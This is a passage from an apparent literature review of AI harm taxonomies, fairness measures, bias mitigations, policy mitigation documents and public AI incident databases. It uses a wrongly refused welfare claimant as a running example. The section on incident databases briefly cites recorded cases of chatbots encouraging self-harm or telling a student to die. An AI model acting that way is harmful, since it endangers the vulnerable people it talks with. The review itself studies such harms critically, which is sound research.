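| She gets no reason that she could challenge | Interpersonal: loss of agency or control | No clear place | Lack of transparency or interpretability | Human rights: loss of right to due process |
| Her health gets worse | Interpersonal: diminished health and well-being | Social detriment, if anything | No category | Physical: personal health deterioration |
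| A poor question misled the model, and the caseworker followed the score | Not recorded | Not recorded | Human–AI interaction, unintentional, after deployment | Not recorded |

The labels are most consistent for the lost money, but a reader who relies on names could still be misled. Shelby and colleagues use "service or benefit loss" for the advantages people lose when a technology works badly for them, as when a voice assistant garbles a message, although it sounds like the label for a refused benefit. Slattery and colleagues call this sort of confusion the "jingle jangle" fallacies, a term from psychology for using one name for different things or different names for one thing.

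Shelby and colleagues' definition of allocative harm causes a further difficulty, because it covers only resources withheld from historically marginalised groups. The disabled claimant qualifies, but the benefit office in the earlier example stopped 4,900 payments to honest claimants, many of whom may belong to no such group. They lost the same money for the same bad reason. A study of wrongful refusals would have to drop the group condition or leave those people out.

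The model's unequal errors receive four different labels. "Quality-of-service harm" usually describes a system that works poorly for the person using it, but the claimant never used the model and may not know it exists. AIAAIC's "discrimination" fits her situation better, while the think tank's label depends on whether the law prohibits this kind of unequal treatment.

Classifying the claimant's case under the AI Risk Repository would leave out her loss. The repository's domain taxonomy combines harms with hazards, and several of the subdomains closest to her case are hazards, such as unequal performance or a lack of transparency. If the model were equally unreliable for everyone, the nearest label would be "lack of capability or robustness", which describes the system and omits the three months she went without money. However, the repository is the only one of these reviews with a place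 for the cause of her loss.

The number of harms recorded also varies. An AIAAIC annotator could record five harms for this one refusal, while someone using the think tank's chart might record one. Comparing totals from two databases that use different taxonomies therefore cannot establish that one covers worse events.

None of the four taxonomies covers whether the office later paid her what it owed. Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, come closer with HARM66+, a list of more than 66 harms in 11 categories. They also classify victims, from living individuals to ecosystems and democratic norms, and consider how long each kind of harm lasts and whether it can be reversed. Under their scheme, the refusal would count as loss of money, a failure of due process and algorithmic discrimination.

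Rating the reversibility and duration of whole categories of harm, however, gives the wrong result for someone wrongly refused welfare. Khan and Prithula rank financial and occupational harm as the most reversible of the 11 categories, partly because welfare can make up the loss, but this person has been denied that welfare. Reversibility and duration are worth recording, but they would have to be recorded separately for each case.

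The statistical support for HARM66+ is also weaker than it appears. To show that the categories do not depend on one moral outlook, Khan and Prithula scored how directly each of 11 ethical theories condemns each category, and reported a "strong consensus" on nine categories. The reported results match a test of whether the average score differs from zero. Since no theory received a neutral score for any category, every category was bound to pass.

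### Missing categories, missing studies and missing mechanisms

Reviewers often use the word "gap" for three different defects. A taxonomy may have no category for a harm. It may have the category, but few published studies may address it. Or there may be plenty of studies, but no account of how a system causes the harm. A reviewer can quickly add a missing category by writing a definition. A shortage of studies requires new research, and explaining how a system causes a harm requires research that traces the steps from the system to the person harmed.

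A review of harms to disabled people provides the best test for missing categories. In *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability*, Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri (2025) applied the five types and their sub-types to 76 publications from 2019 to 2023. They looked for comments by disabled participants or by researchers that connected an algorithmic system with disabled people's well-being. They found 175 instances of harm and grouped them into 48 themes.

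Three patterns were new. Some people with sensory disabilities cannot check a system's output, as when a blind user cannot tell whether an image description is correct. Institutions may also rush to adopt assistive technology because it is the cheapest way to meet their legal duties, and so weaken the support people already have. Finally, systems can entrench the medical model of disability, which treats disability as a deficiency in the person. The alternative social model focuses on what the person's surroundings fail to provide. An eligibility system built on the medical model might score a claimant's diagnosis and ignore that she lives on the fourth floor without a lift.

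Wang and colleagues placed two of the three patterns under quality-of-service harm and the third under cultural harm, a sub-type of social system harm. The five existing types therefore held up fairly well for a group their designers had not studied separately. But the first author did the labelling, and the publications rarely named a harm category, so another reader might have found a worse fit. In a 2024 version of the paper, Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri explain that they did not try to reach agreement on labels because they valued conflicting interpretations.

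A test on incidents also found few new harms. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, combined AIAAIC's categories with those of another taxonomy and coded 499 incidents involving generative AI. They rearranged the categories but found only one harm missing from the earlier literature, which they call "overburdening ecosystems". Most of those incidents did not involve official decisions about people, so the result is weak evidence about benefit offices in particular. Still, the two tests suggest that adding more harms to the lists is not the most urgent task.

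Some categories also look missing from a taxonomy because they are placed under another heading. In a comparison of taxonomies, Abercrombie and colleagues show Shelby and colleagues' five-type scheme as having no reputational harm, but the scheme mentions it under diminished health and well-being. Comparing top-level headings will produce many false gaps of this kind.

A shortage of studies is harder to establish because reviewers choose where to look. Wang and colleagues started with 20 sub-types of harm, including environmental harm, but none of their 175 instances were environmental. In the 2024 version of their review, service or benefit loss had the most instances, 22. But 55 of the 76 publications in the final review came from four conferences and journals on human-computer interaction and accessibility, where researchers mostly study people using technology. Reviewers who searched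 law and social policy journals would probably have found more cases of claimants being refused and fewer of users frustrated by voice assistants.

Shelby and colleagues conclude that researchers agree most about representational and allocative harms and have studied them in the most depth, while the range of other harms is probably under-described. This conclusion may partly reflect their search terms, which named both types. They also point out that environmental harm, disinformation and technology-facilitated violence each have a substantial literature, often cut off from other research on harm. In those cases, researchers need to read more widely before they start new studies.

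Slattery and colleagues report that the average document in their collection covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains. Just 3% of documents cover the welfare and rights of AI systems, and 7% cover risks from several AI systems interacting. Only 13% of the classified risks arise before deployment. These figures measure what compilers include in their lists, so a subject absent from most lists may still have hundreds of papers.

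For automated decisions, the most relevant gap in the repository may be its coverage of how people and machines interact. The team could not attribute 21% of risks to a human or an AI system alone. Some of these risks arise from both together, as when a caseworker accepts a wrong score, and others had no clear cause in the source document. Slattery and colleagues note that existing taxonomies rarely explain such interactions. Since most official decisions involve both staff and software, this gap matters more to a benefit claimant than the rarely listed topics do.

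Even a reliable count would not show which shortage of research to address first, because a harm that few people study may be rare or mild. The repository does not record how likely or severe each risk is, and its compilers call for research on both.

The lack of mechanisms is the most common of the three defects. Li and colleagues observe that most taxonomies of AI risk and harm do not address how harms arise. AIAAIC's working group left causes out to keep its taxonomy easy to understand and independent of any particular technology. That was reasonable for a public repository, but it means that "benefits loss" gets the same entry whether the fault lay in the data, the payment rule or a letter sent to the wrong address.

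The causal taxonomy in the AI Risk Repository only partly fills this gap. It classifies risks by who or what caused them, whether they were caused on purpose, and when. A model that misreads a disability form and a self-driving car that hits a cyclist would both be classified as "AI system", "unintentional" and "after deployment", but an engineer could not repair either system with that information.

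Some taxonomies start from mechanisms. In *Algorithms and Economic Justice*, Slaughter, Kopec and Batal (2020) describe harms and the technical faults behind them, then examine how well US law can deal with the results. The faults include bad inputs, limited testing and proxy discrimination, in which a system uses a seemingly neutral feature as a stand-in for a protected one such as race. Shelby and colleagues find that taxonomies of failures help people examine how a technology might fail, but are often less helpful for anticipating who would be harmed.

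Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, try to connect the two kinds of list. They argue that accounts of bias and taxonomies of harm have developed largely apart, and set out to link five biases with the harms described by Shelby and colleagues:

| Bias | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Representation | The data cover some groups poorly or reflect past inequality |
| Measurement | The data use a poor stand-in for what matters |
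| Algorithmic | The model's design produces uneven errors |
| Evaluation | The test cases do not resemble the people the system will judge |
| Deployment | People use the system in a way its designers did not intend |

The team used ChatGPT-4 to generate 40 short scenarios, one for each combination of a bias, a field (disease diagnosis or hiring) and one of four parties, such as an applicant or a developer. They then refined the scenarios. Each of 251 students was given two scenarios and asked to choose up to two likely harms for each from a list. ChatGPT-4 answered the same questions for all 40 scenarios. The harms respondents chose varied with the bias, the field and the party affected.

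These links are judgements about imaginary scenarios. Each scenario received an average of only 12 or 13 human answers, mostly from computing students who had just attended an hour's lecture on bias and harm. Tantalaki and colleagues rightly present the links as perceived associations. Developers can use them to decide what to check, but not to show that a bias caused a harm.

The five biases also cover only part of a harm mechanism. In the disability case, measurement bias describes the question about a typical day, and deployment bias might describe a caseworker who follows the score without checking it. None of the five covers a letter that gives no reason or an office that takes three months to correct a mistake. Finding out how much those steps contribute requires reconstructing real cases from files and testimony.

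### Which experiences count as harm

Shelby and colleagues warn that their sources affect "what experiences become legible as harm". They relied mainly on English-language academic work with a largely Western outlook, and did not survey the work of community campaigners. People who suffer a harm may describe it in terms that scholars do not use, or may never meet a researcher. The team asks readers not to treat the taxonomy as complete or to use it alone to calculate how much harm a system does.

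A taxonomy can also narrow later research. The main argument for having a list is that it reminds a designer of harms she would not have thought of, but it may also lead her to stop looking when she reaches the end. Shelby and colleagues recognise this tension and urge users to keep looking for harms not on the list.

In ECHO, for example, Tantalaki and colleagues removed social system harm from the choices because they found it hard to trace such broad effects to particular development decisions. Their students therefore could not report that biased hiring might entrench inequality across a whole labour market, and the finished tables contain no harms of this kind. A company that used these tables to plan its checks would overlook these harms too.

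Part of the disability claimant's experience could go unrecorded in the same way. Suppose she spends 40 hours collecting medical letters for an appeal. A strict coder would not count those hours as "increased labour", because Shelby and colleagues define it as the extra effort that some groups need to make a technology work as well for them as for others. If other coders did the same, later reviewers would find few studies of the work that appeals impose on claimants, and might conclude that the problem was small.

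The opposite danger is that a label makes an event seem ordinary. Abercrombie and colleagues call this normalisation. Once an event becomes one more example of a category, people may overlook how badly it affected a particular person or group. For example, "benefits loss" could mean a payment that arrived two days late or an eviction.

Researchers can reduce these problems by changing the categories as they work. Wang and colleagues created new sub-types when a pattern did not fit, and merged sub-types they could not tell apart. They also recorded whether each concern came from someone who identified as disabled. But they drew on published work, so they would have missed any harm that disabled people had described only to each other, or to a benefit office that ignored them.

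## Literature reviews that count measures and mitigations

The taxonomies of harm mostly leave out how a system causes each harm and what anyone could do about it. Other reviews count the tools for prevention. Some count measures, which put a number on a property of a system, such as the share of honest claimants that the benefit office's model flags, and others count mitigations, which reduce harm. People often confuse the two because papers that detect unfairness and papers that reduce it are both called research on fairness. But a measure helps prevent harm only if someone decides that the number is too high and acts on it.

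### How a measure relates to a harm

Rismani and colleagues extracted 791 measures from 257 computing papers. For each measure, they worked out a chain from a *component* of the system to a harm, because the papers often left it unstated. The component can be the data, the model, its output, the user's interaction with that output, or the full system. The chain then goes through an attribute of that component, the measure, a criterion and a hazard before reaching the harm.

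One of their examples applies demographic parity, the criterion of equal acceptance rates, to lending:

P(approved | group A) = P(approved | group B)

Suppose a bank approves 600 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women.

| Link in the chain | In this bank |
|---|---|
| Component | The output, meaning approvals and refusals |
| Attribute | How approvals are spread between men and women |
| Measure | The gap in approval rates: 60% − 42% = 18 percentage points |
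| Criterion | The two rates should be equal |
| Hazard | Women systematically get fewer approvals |
| Harm | Women miss out on loans (allocative), and the refusals reinforce a stereotype (representational) |

An analyst could fill in every row but the last from the bank's records. To know about the harm, she would have to find out what happened to the 580 women whom the bank refused, because the 18-point gap is the same whether refusal hurt them or protected them. Some lost the chance to buy a home with a loan they could have repaid. Others would have defaulted, and the refusal may have spared them greater harm.

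In 257 papers, Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of a component to a harm that users later experienced. The link from hazard to harm is therefore an assumption in every paper. The measures can still be useful. A mechanic can check brake fluid without waiting for a crash, but only because someone has established that low fluid makes brakes fail. For most measures of automated decisions, no one has established a similar link to harm.

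### What the 791 measures cover

The team organised its search around eleven ethical principles for AI, such as fairness, privacy and dignity. It searched two large databases of computing research for papers from January 2017 to August 2023, followed citations back to 2011 and asked three experts for suggestions.

Fairness accounts for 46.4% of the measures, transparency for 21.1%, privacy for 14.2% and trust for 10.6%. The other seven principles, including dignity and responsibility, together account for about 10%. Rismani, Davis and colleagues (2025) put fairness at 45.0% in *Responsible AI measures dataset for ethics evaluation of AI systems*, which uses the same data. The figures probably differ because some measures are labelled with two principles. The 367 fairness measures make up 46.4% of the 791 measures but 45.0% of roughly 815 labels.

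Of the measures, 57.3% assess the model, 42.6% assess its output, a quarter concern how users interact with the output, and 16.2% concern the data. These shares add up to more than 100% because one measure can cover several components. Very few measures cover the full system, and most of those track its environmental impact, such as the energy it uses. A benefit office could therefore choose from hundreds of ways to examine its fraud model, but would find little help in examining the model, the payment rule and the letter together.

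The measures look more evenly spread when sorted by Shelby and colleagues' five types of harm:

| Harm type | Measures | What they typically record |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | 231 | Whether an attacker could identify someone in the data; whether users feel in control |
| Social system | 205 | Whether people can understand the system; how much energy it consumes |
| Allocative | 198 | Whether approvals and errors fall equally on different groups |
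| Representational | 104 | How groups appear in the training data, the model or the results |
| Quality-of-service | 53 | Whether the system is equally accurate for different groups |

That evenness is partly misleading. All 205 measures for social system harm concern either loss of information or damage to the environment, and about two-thirds come from research on transparency, much of which tests the quality of explanations. Rismani and colleagues found no measures for three other kinds of social system harm: cultural, socio-economic, and political and civic. They also found none for technology-facilitated violence, a kind of interpersonal harm. If wrongful refusals led people to stop claiming what they were owed, these papers would offer no obvious way to measure the damage.

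Even the allocative measures, the closest to welfare and credit decisions, would miss much of what goes wrong in the benefit office. Most compare groups, so they would not detect benefits being wrongly stopped at the same rate in every group. Some measure whether people thought a decision was fair, and a few assess design choices.

The counts by type of harm are also the least reliable in the review. Two researchers each coded the first 100 measures and then settled their differences, but they report no kappa for their agreement. The lead author coded most of the rest. The researchers classified each measure by the purpose its paper stated, so the same formula for unequal errors could count as allocative in one paper and representational in another.

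#### Measures without limits

Only 26.9% of the measures had an explicit criterion, and few of the papers that stated one discussed where to set the threshold. Some criteria are too vague to apply, such as the advice that good explanations should be "sparse". Most of the rest require some rate to be equal across groups, which real systems seldom achieve, so practitioners use rules of thumb instead. One common rule requires the selection rate for a disadvantaged group to be at least 80% of the rate for the most advantaged group.

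The bank fails that test, since 42% is only 70% of 60%. The benefit office can pass or fail it with the same data. When its model flags 13% of honest migrants and 3% of other honest claimants, 87% of the first group and 97% of the second keep their payments. The office passes on this comparison, because 87 / 97 is about 0.90, well above the limit. It fails if the test compares lost payments instead, because it cuts off honest migrants at more than four times the rate of other honest claimants. A criterion therefore has to specify which outcome to compare as well as how large a gap to allow.

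None of the 257 papers discussed how its measures could support long-term monitoring, although a few tracked energy use or emissions over time. Such monitoring matters because a single test before launch would miss any later distribution shift.

The review covers only peer-reviewed computing research on machine learning, so it leaves out most work by lawyers and social scientists, and systems that apply fixed rules. Its database search also ended less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. Researchers have since published much more on how to evaluate language models, so a new search would probably find more measures that suit tools such as the British asylum summariser.

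### Changes before, during and after training

Reviews of mitigations for unfair models usually sort them by whether they act before, during or after training. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Caton and Haas, 2020) sets out this standard three-part division.

*Before training* (pre-processing), the office changes the data. If past investigators targeted migrants, it could give less weight to the records that reflect this, so that the model does not learn to link migration with fraud. The office can then train any kind of model on the changed data.

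*During training* (in-processing), the office changes what the model learns to minimise. For example, it could add a penalty for unequal treatment:

total loss = prediction error + λ × gap in error rates between groups

A larger λ trades more accuracy for a smaller gap. The method controls the trade-off directly, but the office needs access to the training process, which it may not have if it bought the model from a supplier.

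*After training* (post-processing), the office adjusts only the model's output. It could raise the score at which a migrant's claim is flagged until honest people in both groups face the same risk of being flagged. This requires only the scores and each person's group, so it works even on a product whose inner workings are secret. But it openly applies different rules to different groups, which may be illegal.

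That legal risk has affected real decisions. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) describes an investigation into Upstart, a US lender. Under a 2020 agreement with the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, a law firm tested Upstart's lending model for racial discrimination and found a legally relevant gap in selection rates between Black and white applicants. The investigators then needed a less discriminatory model that performed about as well. They ruled out the standard fairness techniques, apparently because using race to adjust a model could itself break the law, and tested models built from different combinations of inputs. They found a less discriminatory version that was somewhat less accurate, but by then Upstart had updated its model.

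#### Why the counts disagree

Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, reviewed 95 software-engineering studies and concluded that the field concentrates on post-processing. They counted 33 studies of methods applied before training, 30 during it and 45 after it, with some studies in more than one group. Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, found almost the opposite. Of the 341 publications they reviewed, 123 cover methods applied before training, 212 during it and 56 after it, again with overlaps.

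Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. Hort and colleagues counted only methods that reduce bias, while Nepomuceno and Petrillo counted any study that deals with the period after training, including those that only test a finished model. Of the 44 studies they list under post-processing, 33 also appear in their list of studies on software testing.

Their own labels make it possible to separate the two activities, because they also record whether each study finds, mitigates or explains bias. Keeping only the studies that they label as mitigating bias changes the order:

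| When the study acts | All 95 studies | Only those labelled as mitigating bias | Hort and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33 | 18 | 123 |
| During training | 30 | 28 | 212 |
| After training | 45 | 23 | 56 |

The middle column is an upper limit for each row, since a study might test a model after training but mitigate bias earlier. Even so, the apparent preference for post-processing disappears. The software mapping still has relatively more work after training than the larger survey, perhaps because testing finished programs is a large part of what software engineers do.

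Black and colleagues used a longer list of stages. They screened about 1,000 papers from 2018 to 2022 and found about 300 that identify, measure or mitigate unfairness that comes from a specific choice in building or using a model. Most of that work targets statistical modelling. This seems to contradict the software mapping, but the two teams define their stages differently. The next table applies each team's definitions to things the benefit office might do.

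| Action | Hort and colleagues | Nepomuceno and Petrillo | Black and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to use a model at all | Outside the scheme | Before training | Viability assessment |
| Reweight past records | Before training | Before training | Data collection |
| Penalise unequal errors in training | During training | During training | Statistical modelling |
| Set new thresholds for a finished model | After training | After training | Statistical modelling |
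| Test the finished model for unequal errors | Not a mitigation | After training | Testing and validation |
| Track its errors in use | Not a mitigation | After training | Deployment and monitoring |

A new threshold thus counts as post-processing in two schemes and as modelling in the third, while a fairness test counts as post-processing in only one. When the same definitions are applied to all three reviews, their findings are fairly consistent. Most technical mitigations change how a model learns or how it turns scores into decisions.

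#### The neglected ends of the process

The least-studied topics are also similar across the reviews. Of the 95 studies Nepomuceno and Petrillo reviewed, only 7 covered planning, 7 deployment and 9 maintenance. Black and colleagues found very little on viability assessment, the stage at which an organisation considers whether to use a model at all. They also found no technique for correcting the biases that arise when people work alongside a model, although human involvement is among the first safeguards officials mention.

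Choices made early in building a model can matter more than anything done to it afterwards. Black and colleagues cite a health-care system that was meant to find the sickest patients but predicted their medical costs instead. Researchers exposed the fault by showing that costs did not track illness equally well for Black and white patients. Black and colleagues also cite a tax-audit case in which predicting how much tax someone had misreported selected different people from predicting whether the sum passed a set amount. A benefit office faces the same choice when it decides whether to look for large overpayments or for any irregularity, and adjusting the model's thresholds later would not reveal that the office had picked the wrong target.

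Black and colleagues also complain of too little measurement, but they mean something different by the word than Rismani and colleagues, who found 791 measures. Black and colleagues looked for techniques that show whether a particular design choice will lead to unfairness, and only 17% of the papers they reviewed offered one. They left out papers that only proposed another fairness metric. Researchers have many ways to show that a model treats groups unequally, but far fewer to find out which decision caused it.

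Training in machine learning does not fill that gap. One of the team set an exercise for 37 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. After a lecture on how design choices cause harm, groups of students picked an application, named a harm and proposed causes and remedies. The group that chose child welfare blamed harm to Black communities on a tool's use of only three racial categories, which could not plausibly have caused it. Several groups blamed "biased data" and suggested collecting more data. The exercise was small and short, but it suggests that a long list of mitigations will not help much unless it links each one to the fault it corrects.

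The researchers who find problems also tend to be different from those who develop fixes. According to Black and colleagues, human-computer interaction specialists find many of the problems, often through interviews that lack the technical detail an engineer would need. Fairness researchers develop most of the fixes, but usually test them on a few public datasets. In the software mapping, 48 of the 95 studies used the same set of US census records and 37 used the same German credit data. Only 13 studies had authors from both universities and companies, and the other 82 had only academic authors.

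### Mitigations in policy documents

Governments, standards bodies and research organisations recommend a quite different mix. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) extracted 831 mitigations from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025, including the International AI Safety Report, a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a Californian bill.

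The team tried several ways of sorting the mitigations, including by the risk they address and by who carries them out. The best fit combined a scheme that follows a system from design to use with one that separates changes to technology from changes to human behaviour. After three rounds of revision, the taxonomy had four categories and 23 subcategories. The team also tried extracting the mitigations with language models, but the models invented some, merged others and left some out, so people extracted them instead.

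| Category | Mitigations | Share | Largest subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | 36% | Testing and auditing (127); data governance (57) |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk management (125); board structure and oversight (35) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Risk disclosure (44); system documentation (37) |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Model safety engineering (38); model and infrastructure security (32) |
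| Unclassified | 16 | 2% | "Safety culture", avoiding hype and other broad advice |

Testing and auditing accounts for 15% of the mitigations, more than the whole technical category. User rights and recourse accounts for 2%, or 19 mitigations, and appears in five of the 13 documents.

These documents mostly concern the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and the scan did not consider mitigations for particular sectors or uses. Some of the advice would also suit a benefit office, such as outside audits, monitoring after launch and incident reports, but measures such as guarding a model's files against spies or testing it for dangerous capabilities would not. The 2% figure is therefore good evidence about how writers on advanced AI treat redress, but weak evidence about rules for welfare or credit, where a refused applicant is a much more obvious concern.

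Thirteen documents are also a narrow base, and the team chose them for their prominence instead of searching systematically. A US guide to managing the risks of generative AI (203 mitigations) and a British government paper on frontier AI (170) together supplied 45% of the total. If either document had listed its advice as fewer items, the overall shares could be quite different.

Documents that use the same label can also disagree about what it covers. All 13 documents recommend risk management, but they differ on what it includes. Saeri and colleagues cite an earlier survey of AI experts in which 26% answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, the highest share for any practice in the survey. "Red teaming", in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, also covers many methods, and there is little agreement on who should do it. Seven of the documents explicitly match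 their mitigations to risks, two do so by implication and four do not. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) has since added categories to the taxonomy based on responses to real incidents.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) draws on a much larger collection of policy documents, from a project that scored more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents on how fully they cover 24 kinds of risk and 14 economic sectors. Those scores could show how fully documents about finance cover discrimination, but they do not count the mitigations that each document recommends.

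### Research papers and policy documents compared

About 57% of the measures in computing papers assess the model, while only 12% of the mitigations in policy documents are technical. These percentages are not directly comparable, because one review counts ways to detect problems and the other counts actions to reduce risk.

The two reviews also define their categories differently. If the benefit office tests its fraud model for unequal errors, Rismani and colleagues would record a measure of the model or its output, while Saeri and colleagues would record testing and auditing, which they file under operational process. Moving all testing and auditing into the technical category would raise it from 12% to 27%. The gap would narrow, but the policy documents would still deal mainly with how organisations behave.

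Part of what remains probably reflects what each kind of author can do. A researcher can download a public credit dataset, change a training method and publish the result without asking anyone's permission. She would need a welfare agency's cooperation to study how it decided to buy a model. Black and colleagues suspect that the early and late stages also attract less work because they offer fewer chances for new mathematics. Policy authors write for managers and regulators, who can order an audit or require a report but can't redesign a loss function themselves.

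The subject matter differs too. The reviews of fairness research concern models that classify people, such as loan applicants, whereas the policy scan concerns general-purpose AI. These counts therefore don't show how much of the contrast comes from the authors' profession and how much from the systems they had in mind. A fairer comparison would set research on credit scoring beside policy documents on the same subject.

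Some research looks beyond models. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified the mitigations in the AI ethics papers they reviewed, and their categories include legal and philosophical frameworks for accountability. Another category covers work with users, such as helping staff avoid trusting a machine too readily and designing interfaces that show people how to get a better decision. The list gives kinds of mitigation with examples, so it doesn't show how common each kind is.

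The two literatures depend on each other more than researchers in either seem to recognise. Suppose a regulator orders the benefit office to audit its model for bias. The office then needs a measure and a limit, but nearly three-quarters of the 791 measures came without a criterion. An engineer who finds that the model flags too many honest migrants needs someone with the authority to suspend it.

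#### Little on redress in either

Neither literature covers much that would help a claimant whose payments have already stopped. Rismani and colleagues describe 16 groups of measures across the five types of harm, but none covers how many wrong decisions an office corrects, how long corrections take or whether the office repays what people lost. The closest are surveys of whether people felt in control or thought a decision was fair. The three-part division of technical mitigations also ends at the model's output, so even the mitigations classed as "after training" are usually applied before anyone has received a decision.

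In the policy scan, the subcategory for user rights and recourse includes appeals and remediation, which would count as redress. But it also includes channels for reporting problems, requests for explanations and ways to verify content, so fewer than 19 of the 831 mitigations may offer any repair. The definition also refers to "users", and the user of a fraud model is the caseworker, so these rights might not cover the claimant. Another 30 mitigations come under incident response and recovery, which aims to contain the damage and get the system running safely again. An office could do both without paying claimants the money it owes them.

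A low count does not prove that redress is missing in practice. People who lose a benefit often have a right of appeal under general welfare law. That law applies whether a clerk or a computer made the mistake, and it may never mention AI. None of these reviews was designed to find such laws. Even the collection of more than 1,000 policy documents covers only those that directly address AI.

High counts also do not identify the best mitigations. Saeri and colleagues caution that how often documents mention a mitigation may not reflect its importance or how widely organisations have adopted it. They did not assess whether any of the 831 mitigations work, which would take experiments. A caseworker's check before payment stops would be one entry in a database of mitigations, even if it protected most of the benefit office's honest claimants.

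## Incident databases: which harms are recorded and how organisations respond

Incident databases record what went wrong once a system was in use and, in some cases, what the organisation did about it. Most of this evidence comes from three public databases, which all rely mainly on news reports.

### How the three databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) depends on volunteers to send in news articles and the occasional court filing, academic paper or social media post. Editors then group items about the same event into one incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counts 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit stories they happen to come across, so the database partly reflects what a small group of people read. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident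 Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes the entries as publicly documented allegations of harm or near harm, and the editors do not rule on whether every claim is true.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, automates most of this work in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. A news service supplies articles grouped by event, and language models sort the groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. When Mengesha and colleagues checked, the monitor contained 9,218 incidents and the AIID contained 1,460.

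Some of that difference comes from double counting. The OECD's software groups articles within a four-day window, so a story about an event and a later story about the lawsuit can become two incidents. It also picks up articles about general trends. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They got 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and trend stories.

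The AIAAIC Repository, for which Abercrombie and colleagues designed their taxonomy of harms, also accepts submissions from the public. It covers algorithms and automation as well as AI, so a fixed rule that wrongly stops someone's benefits clearly belongs there. The other two databases require an AI system to be involved.

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the three definitions of an incident:

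| Database | What counts as an incident | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | An alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system | Included |
| AIAAIC | A sudden event that becomes public and causes harm, or could cause it | Included |
| OECD monitor | An event or series of events in which AI leads to one of four listed kinds of harm | Listed separately as hazards |

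The OECD lists four kinds of harm: harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of legally protected rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines a hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to one of these. If an employee at a benefit office switched off its automated decision system an hour before it would have wrongly stopped 4,900 payments, the AI Incident Database (AIID) could record the event as an incident, and the OECD could record it as a hazard.

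An audit that finds unequal error rates but identifies nobody who lost money is harder to classify, because the AIID's definition of an incident requires something to have happened. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) report in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that editors had a backlog of submissions that failed this requirement two years after the launch, and that the database now has a looser category for them called "issues".

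The other definitions also fit some automated decisions badly. A scoring rule that has underpaid people unnoticed for ten years is hard to describe as AIAAIC's "sudden" event. The OECD's "series of events" fits better, but the OECD's list of harms doesn't obviously cover lost opportunities, such as being lawfully refused a loan. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on how to define an incident as of July 2025, and Sidhu and colleagues found the definitions still inconsistent a year later.

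### What counts as one incident

Even with a shared definition, people could count the same events differently. Sidhu and colleagues list several open questions: when an incident begins and ends, whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model spreads across many people or organisations.

The benefit office's 4,900 stopped payments could count as one incident, because one system caused them, or as 4,900, because each claimant suffered a separate loss. If 20 other offices bought the same software and made the same mistake, the total could be 1, 21 or roughly 100,000, depending on whether incidents are counted by software, office or claimant.

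A common way to stop long court cases from inflating the total is to count each harmful event or continuing episode once, together with any lawsuits and investigations that follow. But this gives a single wrongful refusal the same weight as Robodebt, the Australian scheme that wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients.

The number of incidents is therefore a poor measure of the number of people harmed. When Mengesha and colleagues ran their self-harm search on the AIID, a language model found 12 matching entries for 2025. It estimated that they represented between 10,014 and 110,025 separate harms, nearly all from two entries that each described many cases.

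### Harms that never reach a database

According to Mengesha and colleagues, a harm must pass six filters before it appears in one of these databases. Someone must notice it, recognise that AI was responsible, make a record and pass that record to someone who will publish it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition. If half of the cases that reached each filter passed it, only 1 in 64 would get through all six.

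A wrongly refused claimant's case is likely to fail at the second filter, because she may not know that a machine scored her. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No applicant can afford to sue, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the problem. Incidents in which a driverless car kills someone or a chatbot tells a student to die are far more likely to be recorded.

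The databases' contents reflect this selection. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged the three databases and removed duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026. Malicious use, such as deepfake scams, accounts for 43% of them. Victims of malicious use know that something happened to them, and there is often a video that a newspaper can describe. A small number of recorded incidents involving welfare or credit systems therefore does not show that those systems rarely cause harm.

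Official reports may not fill the gap, because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public.

### Developers' warnings, researchers' lists and recorded incidents

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) used the AIID to test whether experts worry about the harms that actually occur. It compared the 869 incidents then in the AIID with the 967 risks then in the AI Risk Repository and with the warnings that developers write in *model cards* on Hugging Face, a website where they share models. Model cards are short documents that describe a model and its limits.

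The table sorts all three sources by the repository's seven domains, with the first two domains combined in one row. The researchers' figure for that row is 100% minus the sum of their figures for the other rows.

| Domain | Developers' warnings | Researchers' lists | Recorded incidents |
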